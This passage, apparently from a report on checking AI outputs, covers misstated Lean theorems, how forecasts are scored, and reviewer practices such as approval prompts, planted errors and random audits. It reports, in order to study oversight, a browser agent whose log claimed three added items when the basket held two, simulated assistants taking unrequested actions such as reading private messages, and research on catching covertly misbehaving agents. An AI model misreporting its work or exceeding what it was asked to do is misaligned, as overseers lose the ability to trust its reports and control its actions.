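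An AI system that has to keep trying until Lean accepts its proof isn't rewarded for staying close to the written argument. If that argument has a gap, the system can succeed only by proving the theorem another way. The resulting proof is useful for checking whether the theorem is true, but misleading as a check on whether the paper is right.

Whether the Navier–Stokes result counts as verified therefore depends on its use. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times. Someone who only needs to know that solutions can break down can rely on the Lean proof, provided the formal theorem has the right meaning. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in other work must rely on the informal argument. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, a machine has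 checked only one of them, and the proof in the paper still needs a referee.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

A written proof can differ from its Lean version without harm, since one correct proof is enough to establish a theorem. It is worse if the theorem itself is stated differently in Lean, because Lean has then checked a different claim from the intended one.

Mathematicians have long looked for a box whose edges, face diagonals and space diagonal (the line from one corner to the opposite one) are all whole numbers. Call the edges a, b and c, the face diagonals d, e and f, and the space diagonal g. By Pythagoras' theorem, the lengths have to satisfy four equations. Someone could write the claim that such a box exists in Lean like this:

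```lean
theorem whole_number_box :
    ∃ a b c d e f g : ℕ,
      a^2 + b^2 = d^2 ∧ a^2 + c^2 = e^2 ∧
      b^2 + c^2 = f^2 ∧ a^2 + b^2 + c^2 = g^2 :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, by norm_num⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", and ℕ stands for the natural numbers. The four equations are the right ones. The last line is the whole proof, which sets every length to zero and calls a routine that confirms the arithmetic.

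The proof is valid because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and a box whose edges are all zero satisfies all four equations. The author meant a real box but forgot to require that the edges be longer than zero. Adding "0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c" to the statement fixes it, and the one-line proof then fails.

This mistake is easy to spot because the proof is so short. It would be much harder to spot if an AI system had used the case of zero somewhere in the middle of a thousand-line proof. Other mistakes come from conventions that differ from ordinary mathematics. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 is 0. A theorem can also have conditions that nothing satisfies. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

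Lean can't detect any of these mistakes because it has no access to what the author meant. It can report whether a proof depends on an extra axiom or on "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step. Those checks take seconds, but someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean has to read the theorem and every definition it uses. The Lean project's own leaderboard for AI systems divides the work this way, with software verifying the solutions and new problems going through a careful review before anyone can attempt them.

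Measurements of how often formal statements are faulty come mostly from benchmarks. One of the most popular, miniF2F, has 488 problems from school competitions and similar sources, each stated in English and in a formal language. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports discrepancies between the two versions for more than half of the problems. Many were simplifications that made the formal problem easier, so a smaller share were false or trivially provable. But researchers had been using the benchmark for years, and school problems are far easier to state than research results, which may need pages of new definitions.

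Research results may still be safer in one respect, because the people who care about a famous theorem will check its formal statement closely. Having an AI system check it would be quicker. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder in general than deciding whether a program ever stops, but this result concerns the worst cases. Programmers can tell that most ordinary programs stop even though no general method exists, and an AI system could similarly catch most misstated theorems, including the box with no size. However, it might miss the same errors as the system that wrote the statements.

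Formalised proofs still need a reader, but formalisation can greatly reduce how much there is to read. Suppose that checking a formal statement and its definitions takes two hours, compared with 40 hours for a manuscript. For the roughly 156 main results that OpenAI formalised, one person could then check all the statements in about eight weeks, while refereeing the papers would take three years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that AI companies are doing only one part of the job. Eight weeks of checking would cost little compared with producing the proofs, so a company can't give cost as its reason for skipping the check.

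## Forecasts that nobody scores

Unlike a proof, a forecast can't be checked until its date has passed. By then, whoever relied on it has usually made their decision and turned to other things. Finding out whether the event happened is often easy, but someone has to remember to do it, sometimes months or years later.

### From a claim to a score

Suppose an AI assistant tells a manager that a supplier will "probably deliver on time". To check this, the manager needs a precise claim with a date and a probability, such as an 80% chance that all 500 parts arrive by 1 March. The manager must then record the forecast, find out on 1 March whether the parts came, and score the forecast. The score matters only if it changes how far the manager trusts the assistant, which is the follow-through step between a wrong output and a stopped error.

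One late delivery would not show that the forecast was wrong, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. To judge someone's probabilities, the manager has to compare many of their forecasts with what happened. Scoring comes too late for the decision that relied on the first forecast, but it can improve later decisions.

The usual measure is the Brier score. Take the probability p that the forecaster gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between them over n forecasts:

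B = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens. In this example, a forecaster gives five events an 80% chance each, and three of them happen.

| Outcome | Forecasts | Squared difference for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 3 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Did not happen | 2 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | 1.28 |

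The total is 1.40, so the average is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. At 80%, each failed forecast adds 16 times as much to the total as each successful one, so someone who always says 80% has to be right more than 65% of the time to beat 0.25.

A forecaster needs two abilities to score well. *Calibration* means that events the forecaster puts at 80% happen about 80% of the time. *Discrimination* means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives the example of someone who picks stocks at random and says each has a 50% chance of rising. If half of them rise, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't make money from the forecasts.

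### How many forecasts are enough

Five forecasts are too few to judge a forecaster. Even if someone's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time in the long run, there is about a 26% chance that three or fewer out of five will come true.

Suppose the manager wants to know whether an assistant that claims 80% is right 80% of the time or only 70%. The manager needs about 140 resolved forecasts to have at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a good assistant and an 80% chance of catching a bad one. Out of 140, an assistant that is right 80% of the time gets 112 right on average, and nearly always between 103 and 121. One that is right 70% of the time gets 98 on average, and falls below 103 about 80% of the time.

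The assistant must have given all 140 forecasts a probability of about 80%. The forecasts also have to be independent. If the same strike would delay 20 parts from one factory, the 20 forecasts that they will arrive on time are nearly a single forecast.

Forecasting tournaments, in which organisers set the questions and score every answer, can collect enough forecasts to judge individual forecasters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports on a two-year tournament in world politics with more than 150,000 forecasts from 743 participants. That is about 200 each, but they concerned only 199 events, and one person's repeated forecasts on the same event are not independent.

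### Organisations that kept score

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports that forecasts are a large part of intelligence agencies' work, but that agencies seldom keep an objective record of how accurate they are. Analysts rarely use numbers in their forecasts, agencies don't routinely track whether the events happened, and managers may worry about what accuracy records would reveal. Agencies had also only recently received clear advice on how to measure accuracy, including a 2011 report by the US National Research Council.

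Mandel and Barnes scored forecasts from a Canadian government unit that writes assessments of foreign developments for senior officials. The analysts put probabilities on their forecasts in internal versions of the reports, but the finished reports omitted them. Mandel and Barnes collected 2,315 forecasts that one division made between 2005 and 2011. In 372 of them, the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might" that were too imprecise to turn into a number. Another 381 had unclear outcomes, usually because the forecast was not specific enough. That left 1,562, or 67%, that they could score.

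The analysts did well. In the main analysis of 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the Brier score was 0.074. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.24. When the researchers made rough assumptions about the forecasts they had left out, the analysts' score worsened only to between 0.09 and 0.10.

The analysts' main fault was being too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that readers would have done better to treat a forecast of 75% as 90%, and one of 25% as 10%. This correction cut the typical gap between the forecast probabilities and the actual frequencies of events from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

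Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, published in 2005, found the opposite fault, overconfidence. As Mandel and Barnes summarise it, the experts did better than undergraduates, but even the best did far worse than good statistical models. An agency that made its forecasts bolder because the Canadian analysts were too cautious could make them worse if its own staff resembled Tetlock's experts. It would have to score its own forecasts to know which way to correct them.

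Even a careful scorer can get an outcome wrong. In the Canadian study, two experts from outside the division recorded the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both judged. If a scorer recorded one outcome in ten wrongly, a forecaster who was right 80% of the time would appear to be right only 74% of the time.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, keeps its staff's predictions in a database so they can be scored later. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to their write-up, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, and 1,345 had come due. Staff had marked 743 of those (55%) as true or false and 115 as "not assessed", and had yet to score the other 487.

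Prieto explains that many of the overdue predictions were waiting for a grant renewal decision, because that is when the form asks staff to score old predictions. This way, staff don't have to remember to score them, but the scores come later, and the overdue predictions may differ from the others. The 743 scored predictions had a Brier score of 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If the 602 that staff had not marked true or false averaged 0.29, the whole record would be no better than always saying 50%. Nothing suggests that they were that bad, but nobody can rule it out until someone scores them.

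The person who made each prediction usually also scored it, and could have unintentionally read an ambiguous outcome in their own favor. Even so, events that staff had rated at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight such predictions. Prieto suggested that staff lower the probability of predictions that feel "almost certain".

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2024) published a similar record of 198 resolved forecasts. It considered its score reasonable but said it still had a lot of work to do to make forecasting useful for its research. Organisations that publish their scores are probably more diligent than most, so others are likely to score a smaller share of their forecasts.

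### AI systems in tournaments

Researchers have scored AI forecasts more systematically than most organisations score their own forecasts. One reason is that developers want to know whether AI can beat *superforecasters*, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on the probabilities they give to events that haven't happened yet. As Epoch AI notes, this means the answers can't be in their training data. A program writes some of the questions from databases, such as whether a share price will rise, and the rest come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system,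 from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

The institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024 and has used a statistical adjustment to compare them with later systems on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares systems that keep improving with a human baseline that stays fixed. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

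*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, points out that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price with each market question, and that this price is itself a good forecast. By August 2026, an entrant that copied the price would have outscored 442 of the 527 entrants, and none had reliably beaten the price after allowing for the number of entrants. A good score may only show that a system had access to a good forecast, so it should be compared with the score of forecasts its users could have looked up.

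Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a team of 10 professional forecasters and a team of the 10 best bots answer the same questions at the same time. The bots are automated forecasters that combine language models with news searches. The next table, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals. Zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

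| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots have almost caught up with the professionals, but one season has too few questions to show whether they are now equally good. In spring 2026 the teams shared 99 questions, and Metaculus (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for the bots' score of −4.87 to 2.37. If the professionals were better by 1.25 points, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 1,650 shared questions. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many would take more than five years, and developers replace their models every few months.

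Individual results are more mixed. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer 2026, according to Wilson. But Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition that ended in September. It also describes a developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. Profits are a kind of score, but people are more likely to hear about bettors who made a fortune than about those who lost money.

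An easier way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened and try to hide the outcomes from the system. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, argues against trusting earlier claims of parity with superforecasters because most rested on tests of this kind. A search tool may return an article written after the event, or the model may have learned the outcome in training. Telling the model to ignore an outcome it has learned doesn't work reliably.

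People who build bots do use their scores. In a Metaculus survey of builders who competed in autumn 2025, two-thirds of the prize winners had read through their bot's logs by hand, and several caught errors in units or confusion about dates. Adjusting bots' probabilities based on their past record improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, roughly half of Open Philanthropy's margin over always forecasting 50%. Tournaments make this easy because the organisers write the questions, record the answers and resolve them on time, and the builders compete for money.

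### Forecasts inside ordinary advice

People also get forecasts from AI systems without asking for them. An assistant helping plan a project may estimate that moving a database will take two weeks, or advise that customers won't mind a price rise. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that every decision contains an implicit forecast. Its author, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, thinks accurate forecasts have become so much easier to produce that the harder problem may now be how to use them.

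Tournament scores are a poor guide to how accurate this everyday advice is. Tournament questions are precise, and the winning bots do a lot of work on each one. In the autumn 2025 survey, prize winners' bots called a language model about 28 times per question on average, compared with seven for the others. An assistant that mentions a two-week estimate in the middle of a long answer has probably done no such work, and it may not give a probability.

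Tournaments also can't show whether the people who receive such advice ever go back to it. A user could compare the estimate in a saved chat with what happened. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations found that users checked facts in 8.7% of them, but it would have missed most checks of this kind because they happen after the conversation ends.

A single user would struggle to learn much anyway. Someone who gets three forecasts of 80% a week would need 47 weeks to collect 140, and by then the assistant would probably run on a different model. A company whose staff all use the same assistant could collect that many in days, but only if someone wrote down the forecasts and checked the outcomes.

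That follow-up can easily cost more than the forecast. The 15 best-placed winners in the survey spent about $1.40 per question on their bots. If a person takes ten minutes to find out what happened and record it, that costs $10 at the $60 an hour used in earlier examples. ForecastBench avoids this cost for many of its questions because a program can look up the answers, such as share prices, but no database records whether customers minded a price rise.

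Some forecasts come due so late that the user may never see the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7% after five minutes of research, partly because a fall might be impossible to verify. The country doesn't routinely track colds, so anyone who wants to score the forecast will have to wait 14 years and may still not know the outcome.

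Publishing forecasts at least lets anyone score them later. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, did this in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The page lists probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, along with the AI systems' reasoning and the status of each question.

### When scoring seems impossible

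Vague wording is the most common obstacle to scoring forecasts fairly. It is usually avoidable, though forecasters often object that fair scoring is impossible. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds. The invasion failed. A scorer who reads "fair chance" as 30% would give that forecast a good Brier score of 0.09, while one who reads it as 60% would give it a worse score of 0.36.

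Some forecasts made in words can still be scored. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), translated terms such as "likely" into numbers and could then score 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, or 56%. The forecasters again turned out to be accurate but too cautious. The other 44% of forecasts could not be scored because nobody had asked for a number at the start.

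Scoring is less reliable when readers have to infer a probability from a whole report. To compare US intelligence reports with a prediction market, researchers had people read the reports and estimate the probabilities they implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that these estimates closely matched the readers' own forecasts. The comparison may therefore have measured the readers' accuracy as much as that of the reports.

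Forecasts of rare events are harder to score, because data are scarce even when the wording is precise. Telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk with the same test as before takes nearly 1,000 resolved forecasts. The Brier score also barely distinguishes a good forecast of a rare event from a reckless one. If an event happens 1% of the time, someone who always says 1% scores 0.0099 on average, and someone who says it is impossible scores 0.0100. Other scoring rules penalise a false claim of impossibility far more heavily, but the shortage of data remains. For an event that could happen only once, such as a particular bank failing, people can only score the forecaster on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

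Forecasts about the distant future are also often hard to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate past forecasts of ten years or more had been. He found it hard to learn much, partly because the forecasts were often too imprecise to judge and the information needed to check the precise ones could be difficult to find. Precise questions are easier to score. Coefficient Giving (2023) reports that, of 111 Metaculus questions about AI progress with deadlines from six months to more than six years away, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023 and others were not yet due.

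Researchers can also score the early part of a long forecast. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics, including some questions with near deadlines. By mid-2025, 38 of these had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts had been about equally accurate overall. This is useful evidence about forecasts a few years ahead, but someone who is accurate over three years may not be accurate over thirty.

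A set of forecasts can also depend on one shared assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Some experts reply that these misses could all stem from one mistake about the pace of AI, and so be far fewer separate failures than they appear.

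Some forecasts change what they predict. If an assistant warns that a project has a 70% chance of running late and the manager adds two engineers, the project may finish on time because of the warning. A simple score would count that against the assistant. Intelligence analysts mostly avoid this problem because they don't make the decisions, though the officials who read their reports may act on them. Doctors face it routinely, and Mandel and Barnes suggest that a doctor whose patient recovers is unlikely to question the original forecast.

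One answer is to make the forecast conditional, for example a 70% chance of running late if nobody joins the team. The manager can then score only the forecasts whose condition held. The Canadian analysts and their managers classed 15% of the judgments in their reports as conditional, and Mandel and Barnes left these out of the scoring. The cases that can be scored may be unrepresentative. If managers add engineers only when a project is in obvious trouble, the projects they leave alone are the safer ones, and the assistant's forecasts will look too pessimistic.

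Conditional forecasts also don't show whether the extra engineers would help, which is what the manager most wants to know. Testing that directly would require running the same project twice. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a free strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the effect with what an AI system predicted.

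## Measures that get more outputs checked

People verify less than they could partly because of how their teams organise checks, which teams can change. The most helpful change depends on where errors get through. In the worked example at the start, people stopped 17.5% of errors. Looking at every wrong output would alone raise that to 25%, while properly examining everything they already looked at would alone raise it to 35%. In practice, a measure that improves one step can make another worse.

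### Making sure someone looks

The most direct way to get more outputs checked is to require a person's approval before anyone can use them. Software can enforce this rule, but it can't make people read what they approve. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had to answer every prompt, and they still approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands.

Required approval worked better in an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. That is far more than 13.6%, but over a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants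 had reason to stay suspicious. Some may also have been happy with the extra actions. For example, most approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

Approval rules also need reviewers with enough time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people commented on 65 pull requests in the time it took developers to produce 310. A limit on new pull requests would raise the share that gets a comment, but the company would have had to stop at about 167 and give up the other 143 to get back to the original 39%. This assumes reviewers would still have commented on 65.

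Smaller changes are easier to review, but splitting a change can increase the total review time. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to get oriented in any change and 15 seconds for each line. A change of 60 lines takes 20 minutes to review, and two changes of 30 lines each take 25 minutes in total. The reviewer may also miss an error that arises only when the two halves run together.

A less laborious way to raise coverage is to send people the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues on catching AI agents that misbehave covertly. Passing selected cases to human reviewers caught about 15% more of the misbehaviour than spreading the same attention over every case, when 1% of harmless cases raised a false alarm. But at that rate, reviewers would get 10,000 false alarms from an AI system that takes a million harmless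 actions.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands, so one decision about a plan might get more thought than 50 decisions about its steps. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, also supports asking less often, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.

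Yan's experiment partly tests this idea. Before the simulated day began, one group set standing rules for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information). For each, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask first or could never do it. In another group, an AI model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest, including all seven unwanted ones.

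| Who decided when to ask | Average prompts | Unwanted actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (a prompt for every action) | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| An AI model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Participants who set rules chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of their decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the group prompted for everything. Yan could not show that the rules saved time overall, and participants felt about equally in control in all three groups.

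The "never" rules blocked everything they covered, but people chose only 16 of them. Eighteen actions are too few to cause much fatigue, so fewer prompts might help more in a long session. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone.

Even after a person approves a good plan, the agent can also make mistakes carrying it out. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. One person who asked for a pizza added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. In a second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants found fewer errors with a flowchart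 of that process than with the two other summaries the researchers tried.

People can also check at a few points during a task. In the interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." As an invented example, suppose a task has 20 one-minute steps, and each check takes two minutes and catches any error. When a check finds an error, the agent redoes every step since the previous check. The table shows the average number of minutes until the whole task is correct.

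| When the person checks | 5% of steps go wrong | 1% of steps go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 63 | 61 |
| After every five steps | 36 | 29 |
| Only at the end | 61 | 27 |

Checking every five steps is by far the best choice for the less reliable agent, while a single check at the end is slightly faster for the more reliable one. The best number of checks therefore falls as agents improve, even for someone who never gets careless.

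### Making people think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts a person who is about to accept an answer and makes them think about it first. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but a quarter of the time it overlooked the ingredient that needed replacing.

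Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. The others had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers found no clear difference between these three forcing functions.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | Suggestion at once | Forcing function | No AI |
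|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| On all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing functions cut the share of people who followed the AI's wrong advice from 64% to 48%. But people who used them still did much worse on those questions than people without AI, and across all questions the forcing functions made no detectable difference to accuracy. Judging from the figures, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%. People who thought harder seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad, although the fall could be due to chance.

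If the same differences held for an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, a forcing function would leave people with about four fewer right answers in every 100. It would be worth using only if accepting a wrong answer did at least five times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

People also disliked being slowed down. Those who liked and trusted a design most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a company choosing between designs by user satisfaction could easily pick the less safe one. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among them, the share who found both the right ingredient and its best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

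Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three forcing functions reduced the influence of the AI's advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a ten-second pause improved people's final decisions. The researchers imposed it only when a participant's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10, so it slowed down the people most likely to accept the AI's advice without thinking. For the doctor in the earlier example, who has 40 messages a day, a 30-second wait on each would add 20 minutes a day.

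*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends asking reviewers a question they can't answer by ticking a box. A team could ask which access rule a change affects and which test shows that outsiders are still locked out, instead of asking whether the reviewer has read the change. The book also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless answers.

### Planted errors

Airports have a long-established way to keep baggage screeners looking for things they rarely see. Many use software that adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Many countries require it. Airports also use the results to find screeners who miss too much.

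Planted errors could work the same way for people who review AI outputs. In the search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of displays and 16% of those that appeared in 10%. Suppose a reviewer's 1,000 items include ten real errors. Adding 100 items with planted errors would raise the share of faulty items from 1% to 10%. If planted errors have the same effect as real ones, the reviewer would miss 1.6 real errors instead of three. At ten minutes an item and $60 an hour, the planted items would cost $1,000 to review, or about $700 for each extra error caught.

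Planting fewer test cases may do little. Evans and colleagues planted mammograms that raised the share with cancer from 0.3% to about 1%, and the radiologists still missed 30% of the planted cancers.

The second use of planted errors is measurement, which requires fewer of them. If a team plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 30, the team can estimate that they catch 60% of such errors, and be fairly confident that the true figure is between 45% and 74%. Because the planted errors pass through the whole process, the result reflects coverage, depth and detection together. Few other methods let a company measure this for its own staff.

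The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that the added images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective, and a planted bug may also be easier to spot than one an AI system makes by accident. A team also has to remove every planted bug that reviewers miss. Anthropic avoided the risk of leaving one in by changing only the words in the prompt.

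### Telling reviewers what wrote the code

A label saying that an AI system wrote the code takes almost no effort to add. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs to check and repair. GitHub's Copilot had written parts of each program, and the researchers had chosen prompts that made it produce bugs. In a program for managing a zoo, for example, it gave lions feathers. The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written this code. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 did not realise that an AI system had written it.

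The people who knew fixed 57.7% of the 12 bugs and the others fixed 44.6%, a difference of about one and a half bugs. The people who knew also reported more effort and spent longer looking at the code. They seem to have searched the code more (4.6 times per program against 2.8), though this difference could be due to chance.

This is the best evidence that a label helps, but it is weak. With 14 people in each group, the difference in bugs fixed was only just statistically significant. The informed group may also have used Copilot more for their repairs, which could account for some of the gain. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, where people only accepted or rejected code, a label had no detectable effect. If nearly all code carries the label, as it did at He and colleagues' company by 2026, reviewers can't use it to see which changes need more care.

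### Explanations and confidence scores

People often treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent instead of using it to look for mistakes. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A chatbot can make a claim quicker to check by linking to the exact paragraph it relied on, whereas adding three fluent sentences of reasoning gives the user more to read without providing anything to check the claim against.

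A better display can save time without improving accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than they were without the interface. Measuring only speed would have made the interface look like a success, though the study was very small.

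How much a measure helps also depends on the kind of error. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an experiment with diagrams of an agent's finished work, found that people who saw the steps as a workflow diagram recalled more of them than people who saw only the chat. The diagram showed that one agent had read a list of existing reviews but never used it to filter out old ones. It helped less when an agent mistook a fictional place on a CV for a real European one, because each step looked normal.

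Showing the AI's confidence has a similar limit. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid people online to judge whether statements were true, with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Participants did better with the probabilities than without them. But they put less effort into a statement when the AI was confident, and they gave the probabilities too little weight, mostly because they were too sure of their own judgment.

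The most accurate arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the rest to people. With the cases divided this way, also showing people the AI's probability added almost nothing. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, people would still get a substantial share of the cases, but accuracy would be barely higher than if the AI decided everything. That estimate applies to simple true-or-false questions for which the AI's probabilities are accurate.

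### Responsibility and penalties

A reviewer who finds an error needs the power to act on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends naming one person for each decision who can reject the work, narrow it or ask for more evidence, and then testing the arrangement with a real rejection. If the change goes live anyway, the named person doesn't have that power in practice. This takes little effort, but the advice is based on experience, and the book doesn't measure how many more errors it stops.

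Penalties give people a reason to check. In the price-quote example, customers bore $800 of the $1,000 that a wrong quote costs, so the firm checked too little. If one wrong quote in ten came to light, a fine of $8,000 for each one discovered would make the firm bear the full loss on average. A smaller fine would still help, but the firm would sometimes skip checks that would be worthwhile for the firm and its customers combined.

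The evidence on real penalties is poor. Charlotin's count of cases with fake citations grew into the thousands despite the fines, but it might have grown faster without them. The third experiment by Shaw and Nave is more informative, but it combined payment for correct answers with feedback, and wrong AI answers still lowered accuracy. Heavy penalties could also discourage reviewers from reporting errors they find in outputs they had already approved, because they would expect to be blamed.

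### Random audits

When a team can't check every output, it can check a random sample thoroughly. The team can then estimate how common errors are and judge whether checking everything would be worth the effort, though it won't catch any errors in the outputs it leaves unchecked.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors. If a share p of all outputs were wrong, the chance that all 300 were right would be

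(1 − p)^300

If 1% of outputs contain errors, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing none. An auditor who finds no errors in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after finding no errors in n outputs is about 3/n.

This assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor notices only half, an output fails the audit with probability p/2, so finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that p is below about 2%. In general, the team has to divide the limit by the auditor's detection rate, which it can estimate by planting errors.

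| Outputs checked, no errors found | Limit if the auditor notices every error | Limit if the auditor notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

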